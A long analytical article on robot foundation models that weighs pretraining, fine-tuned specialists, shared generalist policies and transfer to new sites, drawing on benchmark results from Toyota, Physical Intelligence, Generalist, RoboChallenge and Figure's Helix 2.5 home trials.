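Rollouts of one trained policy measure the success rate of only that policy's weights. The from-scratch policy's win at stacking plates, for example, might disappear if the team trained both policies again. The pooled results are more reliable because they average over many training runs, but all the fine-tuned policies still start from the same base model.

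Barreiros and colleagues have since published the study in *Science Robotics* with the same main conclusions. The accompanying dataset, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), gives outcomes for individual rollouts, so other researchers can redo the statistics.

### Wider gaps at the robot companies

The companies that sell base models report much larger differences. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.6 model on a "Robot Olympics", a set of challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The team fine-tuned the model on each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. On average, the robots completed a task 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task.

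For comparison, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a standard network that had learned from images and text but had no robot pretraining. It never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%. Web knowledge alone was far from enough for these tasks with this much data. This is evidence against the reasonable suspicion that most of a VLA's ability comes from web data and that robot recordings add only a little.

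Generalist published a similar comparison with GEN-1 in April 2026. It covers three tasks and two generations of the company's models. The from-scratch column shows results for the older model, GEN-0, without its pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 from scratch | GEN-0 pretrained | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
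| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The increase from 19% to 64% measures the effect of pretraining, since it compares the same model with and without pretraining. The benefit varied a lot even among these three jobs, from 20 points for packing phones to 68 for folding boxes.

The step from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because so much changed at once. GEN-1 had more pretraining data and computing power. Generalist also changed its reinforcement learning, the way people guide the model, and the techniques the model uses while the robot is working. The company says GEN-1 is more accurately described as a system than a model. It hasn't published results for the new methods applied to a network without pretraining, which would be needed to find out how much of the 99% depends on pretraining.

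Such a test might not fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new methods, because reinforcement learning works better when it starts from a more capable policy. A policy that services a vacuum 50% of the time produces 25 times as many successes per attempt as one that does so 2% of the time. Kowshik and colleagues found in their simulated tasks that practice achieved nothing when the robot never succeeded by itself. Some of the new methods' gains in GEN-1 may therefore have required pretraining, and a policy trained from scratch with the same methods could end up anywhere between 19% and 99%.

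These three tasks are also among Generalist's successes, since the company says that some others it attempted didn't reach 99%. It also reports that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps. That is a bigger saving than Toyota's, but the comparison is between a new system and an old one, and the improved methods may account for some of the saving.

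### Predicting the value of more pretraining

In November 2025, Generalist had already proposed a formula for how much further pretraining would help. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a collection of 270,000 hours of recorded manual work. The company pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of it and then fine-tuned each version on sixteen sets of tasks at once. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the error on a given set of tasks followed

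L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and L is the model's error in predicting the next movement in recordings held back from training. The constants D_c and α come from fitting the curve to the results.

The exponent α determines whether collecting more pretraining data is worthwhile. If α were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the data would multiply the error by 2^−0.1, or 0.93, a 7% reduction. Ten times the data would cut the error by 21%, and halving the error would take 2^10, or 1,024, times the data. If α were 0.3, also an illustrative value, halving the error would take only about ten times the data. A company can afford to make ten times as many recordings, but probably not a thousand times as many.

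Even with a reliable forecast of L, a customer would know little about success rates. L is an average over all movements, so it counts a two-millimetre error the same when the arm is swinging through empty space, where the error is harmless, as when the robot is fitting a plug into a socket, where it ruins the attempt. Small differences in accuracy also compound over long jobs. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of twenty-step jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. A small fall in prediction error could therefore change the success rate greatly or not at all, depending on which movements improved.

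Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots. With 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining had higher average success rates. But the best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all 270,000 hours of pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. One person recording forty hours a week would need about fourteen weeks to produce that much task data.

Five months later, GEN-1 reached 99% on its three tasks with about an hour of robot data for each. However, Generalist describes these tasks as simple, and its sixteen earlier sets include sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes. Only a test of both models on the same jobs would show how far the need for task data has fallen.

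The size of the network limits how much pretraining can help. Generalist found that models with one billion weights stopped improving early as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. The Toyota team, with less than a hundredth of Generalist's data, also saw steady improvement without sudden jumps. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) uses a different kind of data, more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint, and attributes successful transfer to robot hands mainly to scale.

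### Which data to pretrain on

Generalist compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), an academic test in simulation, supports this with numbers that outsiders can check. The team built 365 kitchen tasks, from closing a fridge to packing two identical lunches, and 2,500 virtual kitchens for pretraining a robot model. They then fine-tuned the model on 50 of the tasks in ten other kitchens.

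The table gives average success rates. "Human data" means 100 demonstrations by people for each of 300 tasks. The "synthetic" data are another 1,615 hours of demonstrations that a program generated by varying human ones.

| Demonstrations per target task | No kitchen pretraining | Human and synthetic data | Human data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.0% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 150 | 34.3% | 42.2% | not reported |
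| 500 | 43.7% | 51.1% | 52.5% |

Fifty demonstrations with pretraining did about as well as 150 without it, and 150 with pretraining did nearly as well as 500 without it. Pretraining therefore cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of roughly three, which is at the lower end of Toyota's range. Most of the synthetic data hurt the results here, since leaving all of it out improved them. Nasiriany and colleagues attribute this to the data's uneven quality.

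Variety in the pretraining data helped most on unfamiliar tasks. With 50 demonstrations each, success on multi-step tasks missing from that data was 11.2% without kitchen pretraining, 23.8% after pretraining on 50 tasks and 32.3% after pretraining on 300. Success on simple tasks after fine-tuning also rose, from 53.3% to 62.4%, when the team increased the number of kitchens from 5 to 2,500 and kept the method of generating data the same. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues at Toyota, describes the same limit with real data, where gaps in what the available robot data covers still hold back the models' generalisation.

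The left-hand column may not show training from scratch. For these tests, Nasiriany and colleagues used GR00T N1.5, a robot model from NVIDIA, and appear to have started from its public weights, which already include robot pretraining. If so, the table measures what a second round of pretraining on similar kitchens adds to an already pretrained model, and a policy trained from scratch could have done worse. They also fine-tuned one model for each group of 16 to 18 tasks, so these models aren't specialists of the kind a single customer would get.

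A small test on a real arm gave a similar result. The model averaged 61.8% success when trained on 140 real demonstrations across four kitchen tasks, and 79.8% when simulated data was added. The simulated data included versions of the same four tasks, which the team also mixed into the fine-tuning, so only some of the gain comes from pretraining on other tasks.

### Is the from-scratch policy a fair opponent?

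A sceptical engineer could accept all these results but still object to the comparison. No specialist team would train a large network once on an hour of recordings and deliver the result. The team would record more data, choose a network that suits the amount of data, let the robot practise, and redesign the station to make the job easier. A 2% success rate at servicing a vacuum may show only that training a large network once on an hour of recordings is the wrong way to build a robot for that job.

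The complaint about data is the easiest to check. Earlier robots took about 34 seconds to fold a box, so an hour of data would contain about a hundred folds, which is near the bottom of the range Toyota used. With several hundred demonstrations per task, pretraining still helped on most of Toyota's long tasks. In the simulated kitchens, its advantage shrank from 15 points at 50 demonstrations to about 7 at 500, and most of that drop came before 150. More task data narrowed the gap but didn't close it within the range these groups tested. There is little evidence either way for larger amounts of data, which a determined team might collect.

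The choice of network probably makes the companies' gaps look larger than they would against a good specialist. Physical Intelligence's baseline was a network designed to learn from web-scale data, but it had to learn movement from a few hours of recordings. The from-scratch version of GEN-0 was in much the same position. Toyota's design grew out of Diffusion Policy, a method that people regularly train from scratch on one task, and its from-scratch policies were much more competitive. But Toyota also pretrained on far less data than Generalist did, so its smaller gap could reflect a weaker pretrained model as well as a stronger baseline.

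Even Toyota's from-scratch policy may have had room to improve. Toyota trained it at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as the fine-tuned copy, one fifteenth of the rate used in pretraining. A low rate suits small corrections to a network that already works. Pretraining also used larger batches of examples, which usually call for a higher rate, so the low rate may matter less than it seems. Still, engineers who depended on the from-scratch policy would have tried other settings. Barreiros and colleagues themselves found that details such as how the data is scaled often matter more than the choice of algorithm.

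None of the experiments tests changing the station, which is the engineer's best tool. An engineer could, for example, add a frame for the mailer and fix the lamps and cameras in place. Toyota's results suggest that this would reduce the value of pretraining, because the fine-tuned copies had their largest advantage in simulation when the lighting, cameras and textures changed, and a well-built station keeps those the same.

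The engineer could also put a fine-tuned copy inside the improved cell, though, and use both pretraining and engineering. The frame would help either policy with the mailer. The shampoo bottles and socks would still vary from order to order, and the copy with the pretrained base would probably need fewer demonstrations to handle that variation.

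## Whether one set of weights can replace the fine-tuned copies

Most of the best results so far come from copies fine-tuned for a single task. A warehouse that automated a dozen jobs this way would have a dozen copies to test, and would have to replace them all whenever the base model changed. A single model for all the jobs would be simpler, but until recently it didn't work well enough. On Toyota's real robots, the base model without fine-tuning did worse under normal conditions than policies trained from scratch. π0.5 never succeeded at any of the ten simulated tasks Kowshik and colleagues gave it until they trained it further. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence published results for a newer model, π0.7, which roughly matched the company's own specialist models without a separate copy for each task.

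### Training on good and bad work

Suppose half the people who recorded shirt-folding worked neatly and took 40 seconds a shirt, while the other half were careless and took 80. A model that receives only the camera images and the instruction learns a mixture of the two:

π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_m p(m | o, ℓ) π(a | o, ℓ, m)

Here m is the manner of working, and p(m | o, ℓ) is how often the recordings show that manner in a given situation. When this model folds a shirt, about half its movements resemble the careless folds. Engineers usually delete the careless recordings, but this also removes everything else in them, such as how to retrieve a shirt that has slid off the table.

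*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) adds information about how a task was performed to the model's input. Each training example can include the length of the recording in steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a label for whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. The model learns to associate these labels with different ways of performing the task. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of that task's recordings. The positive label in π*0.6 worked the same way but had only two values.

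The program can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. Training leaves them out of 15% of the examples, so the model can predict a movement with or without them. At each step from noise to movement, the program computes both predictions and uses

v = v_with + β (v_with − v_without)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2. If the prediction for one joint is 1.0 with the labels and 0.8 without them, a β of 1.7 gives 1.34. The result is further from the model's average behaviour than the labels alone would take it.

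As in π0.5, the prompt also includes a short text for the current step, such as "open the fridge door" during the longer task of cleaning a kitchen. π0.7 adds a set of goal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. An image can specify details that the text leaves out, such as how to grip the fridge handle. A separate network with 14 billion weights generates these images and replaces them at least every four seconds. Another network, or a person, supplies the text for each step. The "single model" is therefore the five-billion-weight network that moves the arms, and on some tasks it receives text or images from these other sources.

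To test the labels, the team sorted its recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings could make the model worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving even though the average quality of its data fell. A company that trains this way can therefore use its robots' own attempts, including the failures, and π0.7's training data contained many such attempts.

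### Level with the previous specialists

Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with the π*0.6 specialists on four tasks: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding the hardest item from the varied laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The company had trained each specialist on its own task with reinforcement learning. The single π0.7 model succeeded about as often as the specialists, and had more successes per hour on the varied laundry and the boxes.

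On each of six other tasks, π0.7 came close to a specialist copy of π0.6 fine-tuned on demonstrations. These tasks included making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt inside out, slicing a zucchini and replacing a bin bag. π0.7 also did as well as or better than specialists on four tasks that require memory, such as swapping three mugs. One set of weights therefore performed well against specialists on fourteen tasks, which is good evidence that a network can learn many delicate skills without one making another worse.

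π0.7's training data included recordings of the laundry, espresso, box and kitchen tasks. When Ai and colleagues say that the model works without fine-tuning, they mean that it had no final round of training on one task. They report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data, compared with 60–80% on tasks that were missing from it or performed on an unfamiliar robot. A new customer's job will usually belong to the second group.

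π0.7 also learned from the specialists it was competing with. Its training data included the attempts that π*0.6 had recorded while practising, so the shared model could copy what each specialist had found out about its task. When the team trained a version without any of the robots' attempts from earlier evaluations, it did worse on all four of the π*0.6 tasks, mostly because it was slower. A version without the labels also did worse on all four. Somebody therefore had to build the specialists before the shared model could match them. Physical Intelligence has shown that a fine-tuned copy need not be what finally runs on the robot, but the copy may still be how the skill first gets into the data.

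The specialists also started from an older base model. The team doesn't compare π0.7 with a copy of π0.7 fine-tuned for laundry, so a customer choosing between them wouldn't know how much better the copy is. If the copy folded twice as many shirts an hour, a laundry business wouldn't care much that the unmodified model did well against last year's specialists. Physical Intelligence itself opened a fine-tuning service, the Pi API, six months after these results.

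### Thirty tasks, scored both ways

A public benchmark comes closer to a comparison within one generation of models. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ten robots that outside teams can control over the internet. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, watering a plant and plugging in a network cable. The organisers provide up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task. A team fine-tunes its models on these and then gets ten rollouts per task. It can enter a specialist for every task or a generalist trained on several tasks together.

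| Model | Date | Specialists | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2025 | 28.33% | 9.00% |
| π0.5 | October 2025 | 42.67% | 17.67% |
| DM0 | February 2026 | 62.00% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | June 2026 | not reported | 45% |

Each of these "generalists" was fine-tuned on the benchmark's own demonstrations, so Table30 measures whether one copy can cover many jobs but not whether a customer can skip fine-tuning.

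In October 2025, the specialists were far ahead. The gap for π0.5 was 25 percentage points, while chance alone would typically move an average over 300 rollouts by three points or less. On ten of the thirty tasks, the π0.5 specialist succeeded at least once and the generalist never did. One of these was putting a pair of shoes on a rack, which the specialist did in nine rollouts out of ten. The generalist did better on four tasks, including opening a drawer and clearing a dining table, but only by one or two rollouts out of ten.

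The comparison makes sharing weights look worse than it is, because the generalists had much less data. They trained on about 50 demonstrations of each task, while the specialists trained on everything available. Eleven of the tasks use the same two-armed robot, so its generalist had around 550 demonstrations in total, while a specialist could have up to 1,000 for a single task. In RoboCasa365's simulated kitchens, going from 50 to 500 demonstrations per task raised success by about 15 points for the model pretrained on human and synthetic data. Table30's tasks are different, but a similar effect would account for more than half of the gap between π0.5's generalists and specialists.

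The benchmark's team fine-tuned the specialists, while college volunteers fine-tuned the generalists. Skrodelis's 87 checkpoints show how much results can depend on fine-tuning choices, so the volunteers may not have got the best performance from either model.

Yakefu and colleagues trained four generalist models, one for each type of robot, using only data from that type. This helped the generalists in the comparison, because a single model for all four robots would have had to learn more. The generalist for the Franka arm had to learn just two tasks, pressing three buttons and moving objects into a box.

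### The gap since October 2025

*DM0* (2026) reports that a newer family of models scored 62% as specialists and 37.3% as a generalist. The gap was again about 25 points, but the generalist's success rate was 60% of the specialists', compared with 41% for π0.5 and 32% for π0. Dexmal, which publishes DM0's code and weights, also employs most of the people who set up RoboChallenge. It therefore has an interest in the result, though outsiders can run the published models.

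More entries have since passed the October scores. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a deliberately simple model beat π0.5 and π0 on most of the benchmark's robot types. In June 2026, the Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) put its model first among the generalists with 45%. Its pretraining data, about 38,100 hours, came entirely from open robot datasets, videos of people's hands, and versions of those videos with robot arms drawn in.

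At 45% on Table30, Qwen-RobotManip did slightly better than π0.5's specialists had eight months earlier, but 17 points worse than DM0's specialists. The π0.7 results also show a new generalist catching up with an older generation's specialists. Anyone choosing a system today would compare a new generalist with current specialists, which were still well ahead on Table30.

Some of the generalists' improvement probably comes from training on more of the data. The benchmark's instructions require a generalist to learn several tasks at once but don't limit it to 50 demonstrations per task. The Qwen team says it normally combines all the demonstrations available for a benchmark. If it did so here, its model had many more examples than the October generalists, and the rise from 17.67% to 45% reflects both a better model and more data.

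The averages also hide failures that would matter to a customer with one job. Qwen-RobotManip did not open the drawer in any of its ten rollouts, while the DM0 generalist opened it nine times and the older π0.5 generalist five times. On the two-armed robot, however, Qwen-RobotManip averaged 41.8% and DM0 19.1%. A warehouse that picked the generalist with the highest overall score could easily end up with one that is worse at the warehouse's own task.

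As a middle course, a customer could use one copy per site. The Qwen team fine-tuned a single copy on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from one two-armed robot and tested it on seven jobs, including folding a towel and inserting a disc into a slot. The copy succeeded in 31 of 35 rollouts, compared with 15 for π0.5. Five rollouts per job is very few, and the team didn't train specialists for comparison. A copy that covered every job at a packing station would greatly reduce the work of maintaining copies, even if each warehouse still needed its own.

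### How the tester changes the score

All these scores depend on how carefully somebody sets out the objects before each attempt. Yakefu and colleagues say that in their experience, the measured success rate can swing between 0% and 100%, even with the same model, task and props. To study this, they had three kinds of tester run the same models on two tasks. One group had recorded the demonstrations and tried to reproduce those conditions, another had only just read the instructions, and the third was the models' authors, who wanted a good score.

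The authors got the best results. In one task, they seemed to place a box at random but kept putting it in positions where they had found the robot was likely to succeed. The new testers' results were the least stable because they didn't know how far the objects were supposed to move and sometimes put them in a good or bad spot by accident.

Like Toyota's operators, Table30's testers now match the scene to an overlaid picture, the first image of a demonstration that the organisers held back from training. This makes scores more repeatable, but every rollout then starts from an arrangement that closely resembles the training data. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how a model would perform if a warehouse worker put the bin down somewhere else.

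The benchmark's organisers can't check whether a generalist entry uses the same model for every task, because each team runs its model on its own computers and sends commands to the robots. They acknowledge that a team could secretly use a separately tuned model for each task. Published weights, such as DM0's, reduce this worry because others can repeat the test.

Other robot leaderboards have similar problems with the people who run the tests. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of policies. Some teams that signed up to judge policies often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. RoboArena has since marked the models whose scores are based on few tests.

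RoboChallenge's organisers have proposed a blind version of their test, in which the tester prepares the scene and a program then picks one of the models at random. They hadn't used it yet when they published the October results. It would help a lot in comparing one generalist with thirty specialists, because the tester could no longer favour either side.

### Practising many tasks at once

The π*0.6 specialists improved by practising one task at a time. If a shared model could practise all its tasks together, there would be less reason to make separate copies for practice. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with π0.5 in simulation. Each of the main tasks involved picking up one household object in one room, and the model started with a success rate of about 30%. The team varied the number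 of practice tasks from one to 144, ran ten rounds of practice with 20 attempts per task in each round, and repeated the procedure three times.

They compared three ways of learning from those attempts. In the simplest, the model copies its own successes. The other two use a critic, a small network Q(s, a, c) that estimates how well things will go if the robot makes movement a in situation s during task c. One of these leaves π0.5's weights unchanged. The model proposes 32 movements, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q. The other trains π0.5 to propose movements with a high Q.

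All three methods improved performance on the tasks the robot practised. With several tasks at once, training π0.5 on the critic's scores beat copying by 43 to 50 points, and choosing among 32 proposals beat it by 15 to 21. But models that practised only one task did slightly better on average than models shared across several. The gap was larger on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, where choosing among proposals barely improved on the original model when one model had to cover 64 tasks.

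Shared practice did save computing. With 16 tasks and the same number of robot attempts, one shared run reached about the same average improvement as 16 separate runs with 2.9 times fewer gradient steps, the small adjustments that training makes to the weights. This result comes from the method that leaves π0.5 unchanged, so the savings are in training the small critic. Shared practice didn't save robot time, because 16 tasks at 200 attempts each still require 3,200 attempts. If they took a minute each on a real robot, they would take 53 hours, plus the time to put everything back.

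The better argument for shared practice is that it can improve performance on tasks the robot hasn't practised. After practising a single task, the model got worse at picking up other objects. With more practice tasks, the critic-based methods began to help on unpractised tasks too, by up to 58 points over the original model for familiar objects in new rooms and up to 39 points for new objects. Varying the objects mattered more than varying the rooms. Practising with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with other objects, while practising with different objects helped with both new objects and new rooms.

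Korniak and colleagues found that practice helped more with new tasks that resembled the practiced ones. Practice with spatulas seemed to help with forks and knives, which the robot grips in much the same way. But after practice on 144 tasks, the model trained on the critic's scores lifted wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below its rate before any practice. The version that left π0.5 unchanged and chose among its proposals reached 44%. On LIBERO, where the tasks have less in common, practice on up to 64 tasks didn't help with new ones.

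A company therefore has a reason to let its robots practise together if they do many similar jobs, but not if it has only a single job, where there is reason to avoid it. The packing station is somewhere in between. Its robot handles thousands of products, many of similar shape, so practice with one bottle should help with the next, but sealing the mailer and sticking on the label are separate skills, closer to LIBERO's unrelated tasks.

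### Teaching the robot without training it

A shared model could also cover new jobs if people could explain them to it on the spot. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when told only to do that, but it could load the air fryer when a person told it each step ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). The company had collected no robot recordings of that task, although the model's other data included similar appliances.

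The team then used the guided attempts to train the network that supplies the step-by-step text. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this network as with a person giving the instructions, and nobody had to record new arm movements. This method still involves training, but it leaves the weights that control the arms unchanged. It works only if the model can already perform each movement, so it's better suited to a new recipe than to an unfamiliar kind of grip.

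Generalist used demonstrations instead of words. In August 2026, it tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. With one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its context and no change to its weights, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task (about fifty demonstrations), it succeeded 83% of the time. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a new task.

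The fine-tuned models also had about fifty times as many examples, so the 24-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. In some cases, a demonstration in the context worked better than one to five gradient steps on the same data. Ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which fits Generalist's description of such brief fine-tuning as a reminder.

The company didn't train GEN-1.5 to learn from prompts, and it can't fully explain why the ability appeared. Physical work is repetitive, so a model trained on hours of it may learn to recognise a pattern and continue it. In one test, the company put two demonstrations in the model's context, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did the two jobs in sequence and worked out the movements in between. In another test, the real robot attempted a task after being given only a demonstration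 from a simulator, though the pretraining data contained no simulations.

Generalist describes the tasks as simple and the success rates as modest, and says that skills learned from a prompt are more easily disrupted than those learned through fine-tuning. Failures would also compound over a longer job. If a parcel took five steps and each succeeded 59% of the time, the robot would finish about 7% of parcels. At 83% per step, it would finish about 39%.

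### The comparison with language models

Generalist compares these results with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% on a broad range of language tasks with one example in its prompt, and up to about 65% with around a hundred. Those scores weren't good enough for most businesses either. As later models improved, many developers stopped fine-tuning a model for each language task and instead wrote instructions for a shared one. If robots follow the same course, today's fine-tuned copies will be temporary.

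Fine-tuned copies are still the norm in robotics. Epoch AI notes that most of the manipulation results in its survey of robot capabilities come from models that developers pretrained broadly and then adapted to specific tasks. GPT-3's scores improved with more examples in the prompt, while GEN-1.5 needed changes to its weights to reach 83%. GEN-1.5's context holds thirty seconds, of which a demonstration may take up twelve, and the robot needs the rest for what it is currently seeing. Five minutes of demonstrations would need a context at least ten times as long. Developers have largely solved the engineering problem of longer contexts for language models, but video from several cameras takes up far more space than text.

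Language models still need fine-tuning, but their developers now do it instead of customers, first on large collections of instructions and then with reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence took the same approach with π0.7, training the specialists itself and then training the shared model on their recordings. Korniak and colleagues point out that language models, too, do better on tasks outside the training set when they are fine-tuned on more varied tasks.

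Replacing fine-tuned copies with one set of weights is harder for a robot company than for a language-model developer. The language-model developer can collect contracts, emails and computer code without visiting the offices where people write them. But nobody has recordings of a particular gripper opening a particular brand of mailer until a robot or a person with the right equipment has done it. The robot company could train its model in advance on common jobs such as folding shirts, but unusual jobs would probably still start with a customer's demonstrations.

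A robot's mistakes are also harder to fix than a language model's. Somebody who gets a poor answer from a language model can reword the request and try again in a few seconds. A robot that tears the mailer or drops the shampoo makes work for a person and may stop the line. Prompting could therefore be good enough for trying out a new job well before it is good enough for running one all day. Generalist itself presents prompting as a fast way to reach a basic level of skill, which further training can then raise to the standard a job requires.

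## Transfer to new sites and new robots

Suppose the warehouse company has a fine-tuned copy that packs parcels well, and the company opens a second warehouse with the same job and make of robot. If the copy works there unchanged, the company can record demonstrations and train once, then use the result in all its buildings. If it doesn't, each warehouse needs its own demonstrations, and the company ends up with a specialist for every job in every building, which is worse than most sceptics claim.

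### What differs between two sites

The second packing station can differ from the first in at least six ways. It may handle different objects, such as a stiffer mailer. Its bins may be on the robot's left instead of its right. Skylights may change the lighting through the day. A technician may mount a camera at a slightly different angle. The robot is a different unit, with its own small errors. The workflow may also differ, for example if this warehouse puts an invoice in every parcel.

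Testing the differences between sites separately helps because they have different remedies. A technician can straighten a camera in ten minutes but can't change which products the second warehouse sells. Some differences also matter more than they seem to. Turning a camera by two degrees makes a mailer 80 centimetres away appear almost three centimetres out of place, enough for a gripper to miss the opening.

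Several small differences can together cause a large drop in performance. If each of the six differences alone reduced a policy's successes to 90% of their usual number, and the effects were independent, all six together would reduce them to 0.9^6, or 53%. A copy that packed 95 of 100 parcels at the first station would pack about 50 at the second. In practice the effects probably interact, since dim light is a bigger problem when the camera is also crooked.

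Two robots of the same model differ slightly in sensor calibration, and their joints respond differently to the same command, according to *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, by the humanoid robot maker Figure. Technicians could measure and correct each robot by hand, but that becomes impractical with a large fleet. Figure instead trained a network that works out the position and angle of a robot's hands from the robot's own cameras, so each robot can correct itself while it runs.

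Benchmarks usually cover only some of the six. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. Twelve of the simulated tasks vary the background, lighting and target objects, with up to 25 other objects scattered over the table, but the real tasks keep the layout and lighting fixed. As with Table30, the fixed conditions make the scores repeatable but give the warehouse company little evidence of how a robot would perform in its second building.

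| What changes | At the second packing station | Tests that vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | other products, a stiffer mailer | tests in unseen homes; Chen and colleagues in simulation; Toyota on real robots |
| Layout | bins on the other side | tests in unseen homes; Kowshik and colleagues in simulation |
| Lighting | skylights | tests in unseen homes; Chen and colleagues and Toyota in simulation |
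| Camera position | a crooked bracket | Skrodelis on a real arm; Toyota in simulation |
| Individual robot | another unit of the same model | Toyota, with a second robot station |
| Workflow | an invoice in every parcel | none of these |

A test in an unfamiliar home changes the objects, layout and lighting at once. It measures how often the robot succeeds in a new place, which is the most useful number for an owner, but it doesn't show what caused the failures. It also doesn't test the effect of crooked camera brackets, because the cameras travel on the robot. Skrodelis changed one thing at a time, and average progress still fell by half.

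The workflow stays the same because the experimenters define the task and use the same definition at every site. A customer may define a finished parcel differently at its second site, and a model can't learn that difference from better pictures of mailers.

### From one home to a hundred

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) provides the most useful evidence on how many sites a model needs. It argues that household robots struggle more with generalisation than with agility, since every home has different objects in different places. The company put a wheeled, two-armed robot in homes that were not in the training data and gave it broad instructions, such as putting the dishes in the sink or wiping up a spill.

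The team also trained versions of π0.5 on robot data from different numbers of homes, up to 104. Versions trained on data from more homes generally did better in unfamiliar ones. For comparison, the team trained another model on data from the test homes, as happens when engineers record demonstrations at a customer's site. π0.5 performed nearly as well with data from about a hundred other homes and none from the test homes.

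This result is the best reason to think that site-by-site fine-tuning could end. If it also holds for packing stations, a base model trained on recordings from a hundred warehouses might need none from the next one. But the comparison shows only that recordings from elsewhere can replace local ones, and both models could still be too unreliable to sell. Rivière and Denain note that π0.5 often failed on its first try when tidying a bedroom.

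In April 2026, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, to see whether the robot would follow open-ended instructions there, including ones that refer to objects in complicated ways. The model also made espresso and folded boxes with the same weights, so the test was of one model's ability to generalize across both tasks and rooms. A company that could rely on such a model would not need a separate copy for each job or building.

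Six rooms are too few for a precise estimate, however many attempts the robot makes in each. Suppose a model's average success rate over all homes is p, and the rate varies from home to home with standard deviation σ. If testers spread N rollouts evenly over K homes, the variance of the measured average is

σ²/K + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/N

Running more rollouts reduces the random error within each home, but not the uncertainty from differences between homes. If, for illustration, the success rate typically varies by 20 percentage points between homes, a test in six rooms is uncertain by about 16 points either way even with unlimited rollouts, compared with about 7 points for a test in thirty homes. The number of sites therefore matters more than the number of rollouts for predicting performance at new sites, although robot papers usually report the number of rollouts prominently.

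### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

Figure has published results from many more homes. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there "without any new training". The model, Helix 2.5, controls the whole body of a walking humanoid, so the robot has to find objects, squeeze past furniture and go round to the far side of the bed, as well as use its hands.

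The robot had three chores, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service. It had to collect all 13 to 15 toys in the living room, fold towels completely and put them in a basket, or make a bed with the pillows in place and the cover pulled up and smooth. Partial completion earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety even once. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data Figure had recorded for these chores.

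爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%. If success rates vary between homes as much as in the earlier illustration, testing in thirty homes leaves an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way. The true average in Bay Area rentals is therefore very unlikely to be as low as 40% or as high as 75%, a narrower range than six rooms would support.

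"Zero-shot" here refers to the homes and the objects. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, says that Figure made a separate policy for each of three chores from one base model. Figure had also recorded data for each chore in other places. Helix 2.5 is thus a set of specialist policies that work in many buildings. This would suit the parcel company that wanted one job done in forty warehouses, which would need to fine-tune only once for each job.

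The headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's competitors say its model doesn't generalise at all. That criticism is fair for new chores, which Figure didn't test, but too harsh for new sites, because a policy that had only memorised its training rooms would be unlikely to make beds in thirty others.

### What the 9% measures

Figure also trained policies without the base model's pretraining. According to 腾讯科技, these had the same network design, chore data and training settings but started from random weights. They succeeded in 9% of trials. This is a well-controlled comparison for measuring the effect of pretraining, and the gap of 47 points is similar to the companies' earlier results on single tasks.

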